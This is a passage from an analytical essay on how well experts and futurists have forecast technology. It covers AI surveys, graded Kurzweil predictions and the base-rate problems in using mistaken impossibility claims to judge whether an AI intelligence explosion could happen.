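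One forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey may have been further off. Researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. If Patel is right that AI had solved one by 2026, it took three years. Experts still disagreed strongly about this in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in one survey put the chance of it happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

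Not every survey was too cautious. Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 AI Impacts forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or playing Angry Birds. By his count in early 2023, the surveyed researchers had expected AI to achieve nine of the tasks by then, and it had achieved ten. He also found that multiplying or dividing all their predicted times by 1.5 would have made the forecasts worse.

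Famous predictions have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts, five of which it had settled by September 2026. The forecast of the Olympiad gold medal was correct. The four failures included the claims that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that it would write 90% of code by then. But the one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general, because the site is anonymous and chooses the "loudest" predictions, and bold dates attract attention.

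The benchmark errors count for less than their number suggests because they aren't independent. Most of them probably occurred because language models improved faster after 2021 than almost anyone expected. They are good evidence that sceptical forecasts have recently underestimated progress on well-defined tests, but weaker evidence about AGI, since tests are a poor guide to performance in real work.

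### Old lists of inventions

In their book *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. They included home computers and two-way pocket phones, but also programmed dreams, human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge every item. The panel decided that fewer than half had happened on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright thought the forecasts in these fields did better because the cost of the underlying technology had fallen steadily for decades.

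RAND, an American research organisation, published a survey of 82 experts in 1964. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer sent them four rounds of questionnaires, showing them a summary of the group's answers each time so that they could reconsider their own. The experts gave the year by which each development had an even chance of happening. They did well on oral contraceptives and organ transplants. But their dates were too early for automatic translation (early 1970s), a permanent base on the Moon (early 1980s), fusion power (a few years later) and a machine that could understand an IQ test and score above 150 (around 1990). These are some of the survey's best-known items, so they don't give a fair hit rate for the whole list.

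The record looks better for military technology. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020. Using expert assessors and only public information, they rated overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. This is similar to Albright's result, and both suggest that forecasters have done unusually well on information technology.

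The design of these studies affects which errors they can detect. If Kahn and Wiener said that something would happen by 2000 and it happened in 1975, they were right. Their forecasts could be wrong only by expecting something too early. Kott and Perconti's forecasts had the same kind of deadline. To detect errors in both directions, a study needs forecasts of specific dates rather than deadlines.

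In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues took forecasts from many published documents and government reports and compared what each one predicted, and the date it gave, with what had happened. Forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early. Of nine features that might affect accuracy, only the forecast's time horizon and method made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than judgement. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

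Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data. This finding doesn't apply directly to machine intelligence, because most successful forecasts about computers were that they would become cheaper, faster and more common. Forecasters did much worse when they predicted that computers would match human intelligence.

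### Forecasts of human-level AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI that researchers had collected from books, articles and public statements. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates were between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, whether the person was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and to those already proved wrong because their dates had passed without anyone building human-level AI.

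Müller and Bostrom cite a later version of this work in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* and remark that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. If people always give that answer, it can't contain much information about when AI will arrive. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell by 27 years in eight, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Some of the forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala studied may still come true, since a forecast of "20 years" made in 2010, for example, can't be proved wrong until 2030.

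Armstrong and Sotala's sample is also biased towards people who believe human-level AI is possible. Those who expect it soon have a reason to publish a date, while those who think it can't be built have no date to give. The 95 predictions therefore show that believers have often been too optimistic, but not how accurate the doubters have been.

### Kurzweil's grades

In 2022 the forecasting consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had asked for the study to find out whether anyone can predict the distant future. Arb's researchers took predictions from the writers' non-fiction, judged whether each had come true, and rated how hard each had been to make. They counted a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's clear predictions as correct, and about a third of Heinlein's.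 Many of the failed predictions were about space travel, which all three expected to advance much faster than it did.

In the same year, Dan Luu, a software engineer, judged futurists much more harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10%. Luu found that many predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, were too vague to score.

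Kurzweil had given himself 86%. The other grades for his predictions fall in between.

| Grader | Predictions | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for the year 2009, from his 1999 book | 86% |
| Volunteers organised by Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009, from the same book | 43% |
| Volunteers organised by Armstrong, 2020 | 105 for 2019, from the same book | About a quarter |
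| Luu, 2022 | A list from Wikipedia | 7% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of predictions. Armstrong's volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as less accurate than those for 2009, as one would expect if his accuracy fell the further ahead he looked. Luu used a different list, which included predictions from several books. People can also count different numbers of predictions in the same chapter, because a sentence with three claims can count as one prediction or three. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009, while Armstrong counted 172.

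Graders also treat near misses differently. Kurzweil's 86% includes 12 predictions that he called "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two late. In Armstrong's first study, volunteers rated 27% of the predictions true and about 15% weakly true, so the share counted as correct rises from 27% to 43% if the weakly true ones are included.

Many disagreements are about what Kurzweil meant. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. A generous grader might count music players that clipped to a shirt as wearable computers, while a strict one would look for computers inside rings and earrings and find almost none. Kurzweil is bound to read his own predictions sympathetically. Luu seems to read them strictly, but he gives a good example of why. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year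 every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth was, if anything, slowing.

Most of the things Kurzweil got wrong arrived later than he expected or not at all. Luu attributes this to Kurzweil's habit of assuming that progress in almost every field is exponential. This is a reason to distrust his prediction of a singularity in 2045, whichever grade of his past predictions is fairest.

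For comparison, Luu also graded people he remembered as having good records, and he admits that choosing them from memory could bias the result. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. Luu thinks the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the worse ones applied a few big ideas to everything.

### The missing doubters

Nearly all of these collections score predictions that something will happen, and very few include claims of impossibility. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they expected, Arb and Luu mostly graded people who wrote about future advances, and Armstrong and Sotala studied predicted dates for human-level AI. The RAND survey is a partial exception because its experts could answer "never". The typical expert gave that answer for the use of telepathy in communication, and that forecast has not been proved wrong.

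Whether a failed prediction counts as a success for the doubters depends on what they said. Suppose a list contains 100 inventions, of which 45 arrive by the deadline, 20 arrive later and 35 still don't exist. A doubter who said "not by the deadline" about every invention is right about 55 of them, while one who said "never" is already wrong about 65 and will be wrong about more if any of the remaining 35 arrive.

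The economist Bryan Caplan, a more cautious kind of doubter, has the best record in Luu's study, which scores him at 100%. He makes public bets, usually against people who expect something dramatic to happen by a certain date. He chooses which claims to bet against, picking ones he thinks are badly exaggerated, and he needs to be right only until the deadline.

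## What base rate the record supports

To find out how often people are wrong when they call a technology impossible, researchers would have to collect such claims regardless of how they turned out and count how many were wrong. Nobody seems to have published such a count. In *Futurism's Track Record*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser wrote that a systematic survey would be "nice (and expensive)", and gave his impressions instead. After reading many old predictions, he thought that educated opinion had almost always underestimated what would become feasible, and that futurists had judged feasibility much better but often expected things too soon. A commenter warned that people who don't choose predictions systematically may end up with those that were right or spectacularly wrong.

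Some collections of claims about AI come fairly close to a record that could supply a base rate. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, note that people have called AI everything from impossible to "just around the corner", but their analysis of timing could use only predictions with dates, which excludes claims that AI is impossible. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) has a section on claims that AI can't do something, such as that robots will never do creative things. It gathers these claims to answer them, so it can't show how often such claims are right.

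### What a count would need

A count of impossibility claims needs a defined population, such as every statement printed in *Nature* between 1880 and 1940 that some machine could not be built. It also needs a rule for which statements qualify, set before researchers know the outcomes. Otherwise they can always find a reason to keep or drop an awkward case. For example, Kelvin's letter about flight might be too casual to count, and Rutherford's remark might have been about only one method. A commenter on Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* complained that there are too many ways to decide that a failed prediction wasn't "serious".

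Such a rule is hard to apply fairly to old claims because everyone already knows the outcome, for example that aeroplanes fly. Researchers could avoid this problem by collecting impossibility claims that people make today, but they would have to wait decades for the results. They would also have to decide whether to count claims or technologies, because if 20 people dismissed flight for the same bad reason, their errors are hardly better evidence than one.

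Many claims of impossibility can't be judged yet. The claim that Drexler's assemblers can't be built, for example, has been undecided for 40 years. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 30 have failed because somebody built the machine, 20 are right because a proof or a well-tested law rules the machine out, and 50 are undecided. The failure rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Ignoring the undecided claims gives 60%, which is probably too high, because one working machine is enough to refute a claim, but a correct claim may stay undecided forever if nobody finds a proof.

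Muehlhauser judges undecided cases by which way informed opinion is moving. In 1955, few leading thinkers apart from people like Turing, von Neumann and Good thought AGI was feasible. Many more thought so by 1980, and he believed the share had grown since, so he sees the question as moving in Good's favour. This is a reasonable stopgap, but using expert opinion to grade expert opinion is circular if the aim is to find out how far to trust experts.

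### Thirty failures out of how many?

Suppose a collector finds 30 notorious cases in which an expert called something impossible and somebody later built it. Experts were wrong half the time if they made 60 comparable claims in total, but 1% of the time if they made 3,000. The collector's list would be the same in both cases because it doesn't include the total number of claims.

*Progress in revolutionary propulsion physics* (2011) explains why such lists mislead. People forget mistaken ideas but remember ideas that work, often along with the quotations that dismissed them. Suppose they remember every wrong dismissal but only one in a thousand correct ones. Out of 3,000 dismissals, 30 of them wrong, they would remember those 30 and about three correct ones. Experts would seem to have been wrong 91% of the time instead of 1%.

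Nobody knows how much better people remember mistaken dismissals than correct ones, but correct ones are certainly easy to forget. Few people today, for example, could name anyone who sent the Paris Academy a method for squaring the circle.

### Cases chosen by outcome

Aird makes a similar objection to Ord and Yudkowsky, who rely on almost the same few cases. He guesses that they either went looking for failed forecasts or already knew of some and mentioned the ones that suited their point. He argues that they would have been almost as likely to find four such failures if experts' forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time, because there have been so many forecasts.

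Four failed forecasts would be much better evidence of how often experts are wrong if somebody had drawn them at random. The chance of all four failing would then be one in 100 million if experts are wrong 1% of the time, and about 96% if they are wrong 99% of the time.

The reply is that a few genuine cases are enough to show that an expert's denial doesn't justify near-certainty. Aird accepts this, and says that Ord and Yudkowsky claim no more than this in places. He thinks the cases should change the mind of anyone who assumed that experts are almost certainly right, and that many people may have assumed this. But the cases can't show how far below certainty our confidence should be. If experts were wrong about four claims in a million, they would still be right 99.9996% of the time.

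Another commenter on Aird's post suggested using the number of important advances as the denominator, instead of the number of predictions. If aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are among the 100 most important technological advances, and both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances do so. This method works with hand-picked cases, but it estimates how often successful technologies were unexpected, rather than how often dismissed technologies succeed. If experts had dismissed all 100 advances, along with 9,900 things that really were impossible, they would still have been right 99% of the time.

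Another reason to avoid near-certainty doesn't depend on history. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a critic has an apparent proof that an intelligence explosion can't happen, but one such proof in 20 contains a fatal mistake. If the chance of an explosion would be 40% without the proof, it is still 2% with it. Mistakes in published work are common enough to matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a finding that one in ten articles in Nature and the British Medical Journal had flawed statistical results, though many such flaws wouldn't change the conclusion.

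### From a denial to a probability

How much an expert's denial should lower the chance that a technology is feasible depends on three numbers that no one has measured: the share of disputed technologies that are feasible, and the shares of feasible and infeasible ones that experts call impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 1,000 disputed technologies are feasible, and that experts call 400 of the infeasible ones (80%) and 100 of the feasible ones (20%) impossible. Of the 500 technologies they call impossible, 100 are feasible, so the experts' denial lowers the chance that a technology is feasible from 50% to 20%.

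Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Share of disputed technologies that are feasible | Feasible ones called impossible | Infeasible ones called impossible | Chance that one called impossible is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 80% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| 50% | 20% | 99% | 17% |

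The answer depends heavily on what share of disputed technologies are feasible and how often experts dismiss feasible ones. It hardly changes if experts get better at recognising infeasible ones, because 80% is already close to the maximum.

The famous failed predictions of impossibility show that experts sometimes dismiss feasible technologies, but not how often. Estimating what share of disputed technologies are feasible would require a list of all of them, including those now forgotten.

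The example also assumes that experts have called the technology impossible. Judging by the Cybernews poll, few AI researchers say this about recursive self-improvement, and most of the best-known critics of an intelligence explosion do not call it impossible either. The history of mistaken denials is therefore mainly an answer to a claim that few researchers or critics make.

### What the claims rest on

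A single base rate would also mix claims that have little in common. It makes more sense to sort impossibility claims by their grounds, which may be a tested law or theorem, the lack of a known method, the cost, or a lack of demand. Strictly, cost and lack of demand are reasons why people won't build something, not why they can't.

| Ground | Some past cases | Objections to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
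| Tested law or theorem | Held for perpetual motion, failed for Bickerton's rocket | No free lunch, Gödel's and Rice's theorems, computational complexity, closed learning loops, Landauer's limit |
| No known method | Failed for Newcomb and Rutherford, undecided for assemblers | Chollet's argument from situation, Walsh's meta-intelligence, missing training data, AI's poor research judgement |
| Cost | Failed for Woolley, has held so far for fusion power | Diminishing returns, scarce computing power, slow construction of factories and power stations |
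| Demand | Failed for home computers, held for the Aerocar | None of the main ones |

Penrose's argument is hard to classify. It would belong in the top row if he were right about human understanding, but no experiment has shown that he is. For now, it is closer to the claim that nobody knows how to program such understanding.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Constructor Theory* (2012) that a valid argument for impossibility must ultimately rely on a law of nature. He thinks the old disputes over aeroplanes and nuclear power were more about intuition than science. That is a little unfair to Newcomb, whose geometry was correct, but his standard is good. According to *Goedel and Physics*, engineers fully gave up on perpetual motion only when physicists had worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

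By Deutsch's standard, only the objections in the top row could show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. None of them does, because the theorems don't cover the machines in question and Landauer's limit leaves too much room for improvement.

Objections based on the lack of a known method have a different weakness. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that pessimists focus on a single way a technology might work, when only one of many possible ways has to succeed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) compares them to someone who has walked forest paths for decades and found every one blocked by boulders, which doesn't prove that all the other paths are blocked.

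Having several paths helps only if they are independent. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%. If the same obstacle blocks all five, and there is a 20% chance of removing it, the chance is only 20%. Better algorithms, better use of data and better research judgement might all speed up AI research. But all three have to be tested in experiments, so a shortage of computing power could slow them all.

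Cost is the most serious ground for doubt, and the one on which the historical record is least useful. Governments turned out to be willing to pay for space travel, but that has no bearing on how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI. Only measurements can settle that, and the existing measurements of r and σ disagree. Each row of the table also has only a few famous cases, too few to give a reliable percentage.

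### Upheavals that never came

A sceptic can choose the opposite reference class, predicted technological upheavals that never came. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* compares experts' confident claims that flight and spaceflight were impossible with equally confident claims that hydrogen cars, moon bases and cures for cancer were about to arrive. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) puts superhuman AI in the class of upheavals that never came, saying that, like fusion power, it is 20 years away.

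Lists of failed promises, like lists of failed denials, don't give the total number made. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* has 23 predictions made between 1950 and 2025, and all but one expected too much too soon. It includes only predictions that failed and states that it isn't a census, so it can't show what share of AI predictions came true.

A writer for Gizmodo did better by starting from a list made before the outcomes were known, Scientific American's top science stories of 2005. Ten years later, the writer found that only two of the 16 medical discoveries on the list had led to a drug or a hospital procedure. That is a real base rate of one in eight, but only for early success in medicine. Ten years is a short time to develop a drug, and many of the other discoveries still seemed close to succeeding.

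*Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* makes the boldest use of this reference class. It argues that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, so the chance of near-infinite self-improvement within weeks must be far below 0.01%. That number doesn't follow from the record. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if n fields have never had a runaway, the chance that the next one will is 1/(n + 2), so getting below 0.01% would take about 10,000 independent fields. Diminishing returns also don't rule out acceleration when a field's product can do the research, which wasn't possible in any earlier field. The article does caution against taking its own model as the truth and recommends deferring to new evidence.

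Narrower track records are more relevant, but people also choose which of those to cite. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that the psychologist Steven Pinker seems to have doubted, at each generation of GPT models, that AI would get much more intelligent. If so, this is better evidence about Pinker's current doubts than what Kelvin said about flight. But this is an opponent's account, and someone who underestimated each new model could still be right that progress won't run away.

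Some forecasters on the other side also have good records. The philosopher Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI progress up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, according to jefftk's *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026). His record is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but he earned it by predicting progress led by people, and the new forecast depends on what happens once AI is leading it.

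### Which class to use

An intelligence explosion belongs to both reference classes, because some experts have dismissed it and others have promised it too soon. The historical record does not show which class to prefer. Believers tend to cite real cases of mistaken denial, while sceptics tend to cite real cases of broken promises.

Mistaken denials are evidence about whether people can build something, whereas broken promises are mostly evidence about whether it will arrive on time. Fusion power, for example, is decades late but may well be possible. A person can therefore consistently distrust both a physicist who calls a machine impossible and an entrepreneur who promises it within five years.

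The usual remedy is to use a smaller class of closer matches. For an intelligence explosion, these would be technologies that could design their own successors without human help. As far as Ball knows, there has never been one. Any class with enough members to give a percentage therefore has to include things that differ from AI in the respect that matters most.

Williams thinks it reasonable to start by giving a low probability to the view that AI will soon improve itself rapidly and become superintelligent, because extraordinary things rarely happen. But he knows of no conclusive argument against it, and he thinks sceptics have to accept that it might be right. He adds that the strongest sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will improve, not whether it will keep improving.

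Something that is not impossible may still be unlikely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* accepts that experts have often been wrong about impossibility, yet puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years below 1%. That estimate may be far too low, but it is consistent with the experts' record of error.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives a 95% chance that no law of nature forbids an intelligence explosion. If no law forbids one, they give a 40% chance that the returns to research are high enough to start it. If it starts, they give a 50% chance that it continues until AI is far beyond human ability. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 19%. If history then convinces them that no law forbids an explosion, their estimate rises only to 20%. Doubling the chance that returns are high enough would raise it to 38%, but past mistakes about aeroplanes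 or rockets can't show whether returns are that high.
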